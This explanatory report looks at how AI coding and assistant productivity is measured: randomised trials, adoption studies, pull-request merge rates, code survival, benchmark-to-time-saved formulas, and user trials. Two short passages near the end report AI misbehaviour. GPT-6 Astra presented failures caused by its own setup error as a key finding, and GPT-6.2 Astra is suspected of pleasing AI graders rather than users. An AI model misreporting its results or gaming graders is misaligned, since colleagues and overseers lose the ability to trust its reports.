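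Randomised experiments give the best evidence of cause. They can also measure effects on other people, as *Echoes of AI* did for the programmers who inherited the code. Records are the easiest evidence to collect in large numbers, but they are the hardest to interpret.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

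The outcome was the developer's total working time, including any revisions after code review. Most of the changes had to satisfy the project's usual reviewers, so rushing out bad code would not have helped much. The developers also defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into three.

The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

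An evaluator who counted lines of code instead would have reported a large gain. Developers wrote 47% more lines, relative to the forecast length of the tasks, when they could use AI.

Companies often count lines of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. Kwa's assumption needs checking, since more lines did not mean faster work in the 2025 trial.

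Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they had less to gain from help. But the study had only 16 developers, so such breakdowns are suggestive at best.

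The 19% figure is now out of date. It describes early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects very well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between people's estimates and the measured effect is still relevant, because much of the evidence on AI and productivity relies on such estimates.

### Developers who would not work without AI

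METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. It covered 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest a speed-up, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

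The main problem was that more developers refused to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, or by 38%. If the developer submits only the six tasks with one-hour savings to a trial, the trial measures a cut from 60 hours to 54, or 10%. That result is far too low for the developer's work as a whole, even if the randomisation works perfectly.

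METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. But the problem had already appeared in the first trial. One participant wrote on LessWrong, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The 2025 slowdown may therefore also have been somewhat overstated.

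Other problems arose after the tasks were randomly assigned. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and people could affect the measured speed-up. Adjusting for both raises the overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The author chose values to favour a high speed-up, so the 20% shows how large a speed-up selection could hide and isn't a best guess.

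METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to accept the no-AI condition. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but those tasks would be less like their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make it harder for developers to hold back individual tasks, but the heaviest AI users would be even less likely to sign up.

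### Projects that adopt an AI tool

Where a trial is impractical, an evaluator can look at projects that chose to adopt a tool. Simply comparing them before and after isn't enough, because software projects grow anyway. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences:

effect = change among adopters − change among similar non-adopters

Suppose adopters go from 100 code warnings to 150 while similar projects go from 100 to 115. The estimated effect is 50 − 15 = 35 extra warnings, about 30% more than the adopters would otherwise have had.

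*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 806 GitHub projects that had added Cursor configuration files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 projects that had a similar history but had not adopted Cursor.

| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
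| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (not significant) |
| Code warnings | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

The averages don't show how the effects changed over time. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second. After that, neither measure of output was significantly higher, but warnings and complexity stayed up. An evaluator would have reported a burst of productivity from the first month alone, but mostly increased warnings and complexity from the sixth month alone.

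A bigger program has more warnings and more branches, so these totals can rise even if each line is no worse. When He and colleagues accounted for growth in code size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%.

He and colleagues also found that projects added less code after their complexity had risen. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel out the gain from Cursor, so it can't fully explain why the gain was so brief. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and used it less.

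The threat to this design is that adopters might have changed anyway. A team may install Cursor to build a large feature that would have made its code longer and more complex even without the tool. He and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption, and they found larger effects on quality in projects where Cursor's users made at least 80% of the commits. Both results make their explanation more plausible, but neither rules out a planned burst of work. Other problems probably make the effect look too small. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and many of the comparison projects may have been using other AI tools.

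Two later studies suggest that the trade-off depends on the project. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that coding agents greatly increased output only where they were the project's first visible AI tool, but risks to maintainability rose either way. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), quality fell most in projects with the least developed practices for working with AI, such as keeping written instructions for agents alongside the code. Projects with better practices increased the code they added by 69%, compared with 48% for the others, so writing less code doesn't explain their smaller drop in quality. But teams that write such instructions may be more careful in general, so copying the instructions might not bring the same benefit.

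### What a merge rate mixes together

Public repositories record what happened to hundreds of thousands of pull requests by agents, and the merge rate is the easiest figure to extract. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that 76.8% of 31,268 pull requests by agents were merged, compared with 82.8% of 6,135 by people.

The same agent can have very different merge rates in different samples. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports a merge rate of 83.8% for Claude Code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports 61%, from a sample that covers popular projects and leaves out pull requests that no person commented on.

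One reason is the choice of tasks. In this invented example, agent B does better than agent A on both kinds of work:

| | Documentation | New features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 merged (90%) | 10 of 20 merged (50%) | 82% |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 merged (95%) | 44 of 80 merged (55%) | 63% |

Agent A still has the higher overall rate because developers mostly gave it easy work. Comparing agents on one kind of task at a time removes this distortion if the tasks within each kind are about equally hard.

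The effect of reviewers' leniency is harder to remove, because a lenient project merges work that a strict one would send back. The contributor's standing can also matter. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, researchers were using contributors' standing to explain merge decisions on GitHub before coding agents existed. METR's maintainer study controlled for such differences, but records of ordinary use have no such controls.

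The rejection rate for pull requests overstates how often agents fail. Peralta and colleagues read 717 pull requests to find the reasons behind the decisions. Of the 353 rejected ones, only 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests failed or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

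Merged work can also include failures that were fixed during review. In 15.4% of the 364 merged cases, the agent made changes a reviewer had asked for, or reviewers fixed the work themselves. This happened in 29 of 49 merged pull requests by GitHub's Copilot but only one of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. The projects that used Codex may have reviewed its work less closely, so the low count doesn't show that the work was nearly flawless.

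Often no person appears to have reviewed the work. Figures in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) imply that people took a recorded part in reviewing only about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human pull requests in the same projects. Some people will have read the code without leaving a comment, but a merge doesn't always mean that a reviewer judged the code to be good.

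### What happens after the merge

Following merged code for weeks or months avoids some of these problems. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked how long lines of code lasted before anyone changed or deleted them. *Who Finishes the Job?* looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in the original one. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed every added line in 182 projects and sorted the later changes by purpose.

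| Source | Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| *Who Finishes the Job?* | Merged pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

Agents seem to do better in the first row and people in the other two, but the rows measure different things. Developers change code for many reasons, including to add features, so code that is soon changed isn't necessarily poor. Code may also go unchanged for a long time only because nobody has found its bugs yet.

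Early rework is a narrower measure. Within 14 days of merging, developers had changed 8.3% of the lines written by agents that work under a developer's supervision (mainly Copilot and Codex), 12.0% of those written by Devin, which works more independently, and 9.6% of those written by people. This gives little support to the fear that teams merge agents' code and then quickly throw it away.

Xia and Miller also found no clear difference in how often developers changed the code overall, but agents' lines were corrected at a 49% higher rate, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 112%.

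Reverts, in which a developer completely undoes a change, are less informative. Xia and Miller's estimate for agents was 42% higher, but the margin of error runs from 43% lower to more than three times as high. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) adds that developers sometimes undo sound work because they are redesigning that part of the program.

These results depend heavily on whether researchers give equal weight to each line or to each pull request. Rahman and colleagues give an example with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. The 28.0% and 34.5% in the table give each pull request equal weight. The difference between agents and people is no longer significant when every line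 counts equally.

In a second study, Rahman and colleagues ran 88 versions of their analysis on the same code. Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when they treated every line as independent, but in only three when they accounted for how lines in the same project tend to change together. When they applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on how they sorted changes by purpose.

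The higher rate of bug fixes is still fairly credible for the agents of 2025 and early 2026, because two research teams found it with different methods, both comparing code within the same projects. The difference is small in absolute terms, at a little over one extra fix per 100 merged pull requests in the first month. Neither team could ensure that agents and people had equally difficult tasks. Some of the "human" code was probably also written with AI help, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

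In Xia and Miller's data, agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. The lack of review may be a cause, but projects that skip reviews may also have other bad habits, so this doesn't prove that more review would reduce the extra maintenance.

### Work passed to colleagues

A tool can save its user time by giving someone else more work. In software, some of this extra work is visible in the project's history. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, people made more than half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person's commit in the following month corrected something were about 9% higher.

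Most offices keep no such record, so the evidence comes from surveys. BetterUp, a company that sells workplace coaching, and the Stanford Social Media Lab use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. In BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of US desk workers said they had received workslop in the past month and estimated that each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. The two figures agree only if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop (4,000 × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million).

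All of this is self-reported. Respondents decided what counted as workslop, and guessed how long it had taken them and whether AI had produced it. Identifying AI's involvement is difficult because people often conceal their use of it. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 55% said they had passed off AI-generated material as their own. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks, although many also reported gains in efficiency. The developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower, so a figure like "two hours" deserves little confidence. BetterUp's headline figures also lack a comparison with the time people spend repairing bad work that colleagues wrote without AI.

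Better evidence would require timing everyone who handles the work. Suppose an analyst saves three hours by having a model draft a report, but five colleagues each need an extra 45 minutes to understand it. Timing only the analyst would show a three-hour gain, even though the company lost 45 minutes overall. An evaluator could randomly choose which reports the analyst drafts with AI, then ask recipients to log the time they spend on reading, questions and corrections, without telling them which reports were drafted with AI.

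## Estimating results in use from a benchmark score

The time a team saves by using a model depends on how often the model succeeds and on how long people spend checking its output, repairing the usable attempts and replacing the others. Most benchmark scores don't include the time people spend on this work, so a model that succeeds on 38% of tasks may not save 38% of the team's time.

### From a success rate to minutes saved

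Suppose a task takes a person 78 minutes. A model's attempts are usable 38% of the time, after 26 minutes of repair, as METR's August 2025 figures suggest. Assume also that someone spends 10 minutes reviewing every attempt, and that a person redoes the failures by hand. Then:

expected time = R + p × F + (1 − p) × H

= 10 + 0.38 × 26 + 0.62 × 78 ≈ 68 minutes

Here R is the review time, p the share of usable attempts, F the time to fix a usable attempt, and H the time to do the task by hand. The saving is about 10 minutes, or 12.5%. The formula leaves out the model's working time, assuming the person can do something else while waiting.

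Rearranging the formula shows where the saving comes from:

minutes saved = p × (H − F) − R

Each usable attempt saves 52 minutes, but every attempt takes 10 minutes to review. The table shows the minutes saved per task for other values, with losses as negative numbers.

| Review time | 20% usable | 38% usable | 60% usable | 80% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 15 | 26 | 37 |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 10 | 21 | 32 |
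| 20 minutes | −10 | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| 30 minutes | −20 | −10 | 1 | 12 |

With a 10-minute review, using AI takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 19% of attempts are usable. At a 38% success rate, the same is true if review takes more than about 20 minutes. Even a model that always succeeded would save only 42 of the 78 minutes, because someone would still have to review and repair its work. Developers in METR's first trial did lose time, taking 19% longer when they could use AI.

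### Where the conversion breaks

The result depends on what people do with failed attempts. Going by METR's averages, attempts that failed the tests needed about 48 minutes of repair, compared with 78 minutes to start again. If people repaired those attempts too, the expected time would fall to about 50 minutes and the saving would rise to 36%. That is probably too optimistic, because METR's reviewers could see the human solution when they estimated the repairs, and someone without it would first have to find out what was wrong.

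Averages can also hide a link between success and task length. Suppose half of the tasks take 20 minutes by hand and the model succeeds on 66% of them, while the other half take 136 minutes and it succeeds on 10%. The averages are still 78 minutes and 38%. If repair takes a third of the time needed by hand, it still averages 26 minutes. But the model now loses about a minute per task instead of saving 10, because most of its successes are on short tasks, where there is little time to save. A success rate for each range of task lengths would show the link.

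The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, about 6% of all tasks will have an undetected failure. The whole saving disappears if each of those failures takes about two and a half hours longer to deal with later than it would have taken to catch.

### Medical advice for members of the public

The calculation assumes that a competent person reviews the work. Many chatbot users can't judge the answer and may not know what information the model needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

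Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. Participants had to decide what level of care the person needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly.

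| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with a model, and named a relevant condition more often. The trial found no benefit from offering people these models, though a hospital that looked only at the first row would have expected a large one.

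Information was lost both when participants described their symptoms and when they used the models' answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. One user described stomach pain without saying where it was, and the model suggested indigestion when the scenario was about gallstones. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more. Participants left many of these conditions out of their final answers, partly because the models also mentioned conditions that didn't fit. More information was therefore lost after the model had given a useful answer than before.

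Bean, Payne and colleagues also had language models play the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, so a test with simulated users would have missed much of the problem.

All three models date from 2024 and are obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. A newer model may ask where the pain is instead of waiting for the user to mention it, and give one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. Higher scores on the full scenarios wouldn't show this improvement, since the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. HealthBench can't show it either, because nobody has to act on the reply. Measuring it requires a new trial with real users and a control group.

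Professional users don't always prevent such losses. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a tool from the health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. This is more a warning about validation by the developer than evidence about chatbots, since the tool is not a language model.

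### Whether rankings carry over

Someone choosing between models may only need the benchmark to rank them in the same order as their results in use, even if the percentages differ. To check this, an evaluator ranks the models both ways and calculates the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

Such a check needs many models. With 15 models, a rank correlation of about 0.52 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With six, the correlation must reach about 0.89, and with five, the number METR's maintainers reviewed, the two rankings must be identical. Leading models also tend to have similar scores, so small errors can change their order.

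Evidence on whether early scores predict later results is therefore scattered, and some of it is discouraging. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two linked experiments on research ideas, with models from 2024 and 2025. In the first, judges rated a language model's ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas but less feasible. In the second, experts carried out both sets of ideas. The model's ideas lost their advantage in novelty, and reviewers gave higher ratings to the finished projects based on the researchers' ideas. An evaluator who scored only the proposals would have misjudged which ideas led to better research.

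Users' opinions can also differ from benchmark results. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that feedback on the model has been mostly negative. By this account, the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression of other people's comments, and users with complaints may be more likely to post them. A blind test in which users tried several models on their own tasks would be much better evidence.

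In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI expect progress on benchmarks of paid digital work to go along with economic usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. That seems right for a benchmark like GDPval, whose briefs supply the context an employee would have to find. A large rise in GDPval scores is a good reason to try a model again, but not to remove the person who checks its work.

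### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid estimating results in use from benchmark scores by testing models on the work its staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 version of the test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

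In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items that Epoch would use to evaluate an employee. But Hong, Burnham and Bye say that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the items they met may have been the easier ones.

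One failure shows why the missing items matter. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Most of the experiment's steps may have been done correctly, but a colleague who relied on the conclusion would have been misled. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

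Hong tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index. None of the six met the standard for employees.

The result needs some caution. A model that fails all 11 tasks with one attempt at each could still have a true success rate as high as about 24%. The tasks also come from a single research organisation with demanding standards. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test difficult, but it also means "no task automated" partly reflects which tasks remain. An evaluator who wants to track progress should keep solved tasks in the count.

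### Whether the gap will close

The gap between scores and usefulness may exist because evaluators ask for too little and give no feedback, a possibility METR raised about its own studies. If so, better instructions would close part of the gap now. Developers would close more of it by training models on softer goals, such as clear code and good judgment, graded with rubrics and model judges.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think there is a more persistent gap between performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but describe this gap as a "growing chasm". Developers can train a model on millions of tasks with automatic checks, but no such check exists for whether a research question was worth asking.

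The main evidence they cite comes from their own project, CRUX. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes its method, called shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good but unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade what the agent produces. This avoids relying on narrow tasks with known answers or on ordinary peer review, which is overstretched and partly a matter of luck. The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the researchers clearly rejected both of its papers.

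Two papers are a small sample, and authors may harshly judge a rival answer to their own question. The agents also had no scientific help, so the test can't show how much a few comments from a supervisor would have changed. Most importantly, the test shows a large gap at one point in time. Showing that the gap is growing would take at least two rounds with comparable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models.

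Several results fit the more optimistic view:

- Instructions about code quality greatly reduced erosion in SlopCodeBench, and a prompt that made GPT-5 inspect its own files raised its GDPval win rate by five points.
- METR found that progress up to May 2025 was no slower on messier tasks than on cleaner ones.
- The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, although people, not tests, judge that work.
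- Epoch has already handed part of one task to a model, and Hong and colleagues expect more to follow.

Other results make it less likely that instructions and training will be enough. With the quality prompt, GPT-5.5 wrote tidier code but solved fewer SlopCodeBench checkpoints. No formatting instruction would have stopped GPT-6 Astra from mistaking its own setup error for a discovery. Training on softer goals also depends on the graders, and the small medical model that learned to satisfy rubrics became less accurate and more long-winded. Mowshowitz suspects a similar problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader would like, whether or not the user wants it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company needs to do more to make its models "nice to work with" and promised to prioritise this.

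In METR's data, maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference could be due to chance. The gap between a benchmark score and another measure can mislead once the benchmark is nearly solved. A score of 99% can hardly rise further, so the gap will shrink as the other measure improves, even if AI still can't do the hardest open-ended work.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "open-ended" for two kinds of work. Grading a freelance project takes human judgment, but the client has already decided what to make. The gap is closing quickly on such work. In research, the agent must also decide what is worth doing and what its results mean. The CRUX papers and Epoch's pilot experiment both failed at this, and no repeated measurement yet shows how fast models are improving at it. Repeating the same research tasks with successive models, with and without a round of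 expert comments, would test both explanations.

### What a score report should state

Readers can convert a score into an expectation only if the report supplies the other numbers in the calculation. An invented report for a coding model might state:

> The model made one attempt, without feedback, at each of 60 changes requested in two mature JavaScript projects. Maintainers spent an average of 10 minutes reviewing each attempt. They could use 23 of the 60 (38%, ±12 points) after repairing them for an average of 26 minutes each. Those 23 covered 17 of the 31 tasks that take a maintainer less than an hour and 6 of the 29 longer ones. Under the same rules, the maintainers could use 70% of their colleagues' first attempts. One of the model's attempts would have deleted users' data.

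A team with similar projects could put its own task lengths and review times into the formula. It could also see that the model is a better choice for short tasks, that 70% is a more realistic target than 100%, and that someone has to check for lost data. The report should give the model's version, reasoning effort, prompt and cost, as well as any tasks the evaluator removed and why. If the users aren't experts, the report should also compare the results of people working with the model to those of similar people working without it, as in the medical trial.

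For a team whose work is quite different from the benchmark's tasks, no published score can replace a test on its own tasks. An Epoch AI essay, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, recommends choosing a set of tasks that people do regularly and checking at intervals how well AI does them. A small test gives only a rough success rate. With 20 tasks and a success rate of 38%, the margin of error would be about 21 points either way. But the team can also use the test to time its own reviews and repairs, which matters because ten extra minutes of review cancelled the saving in the example above.
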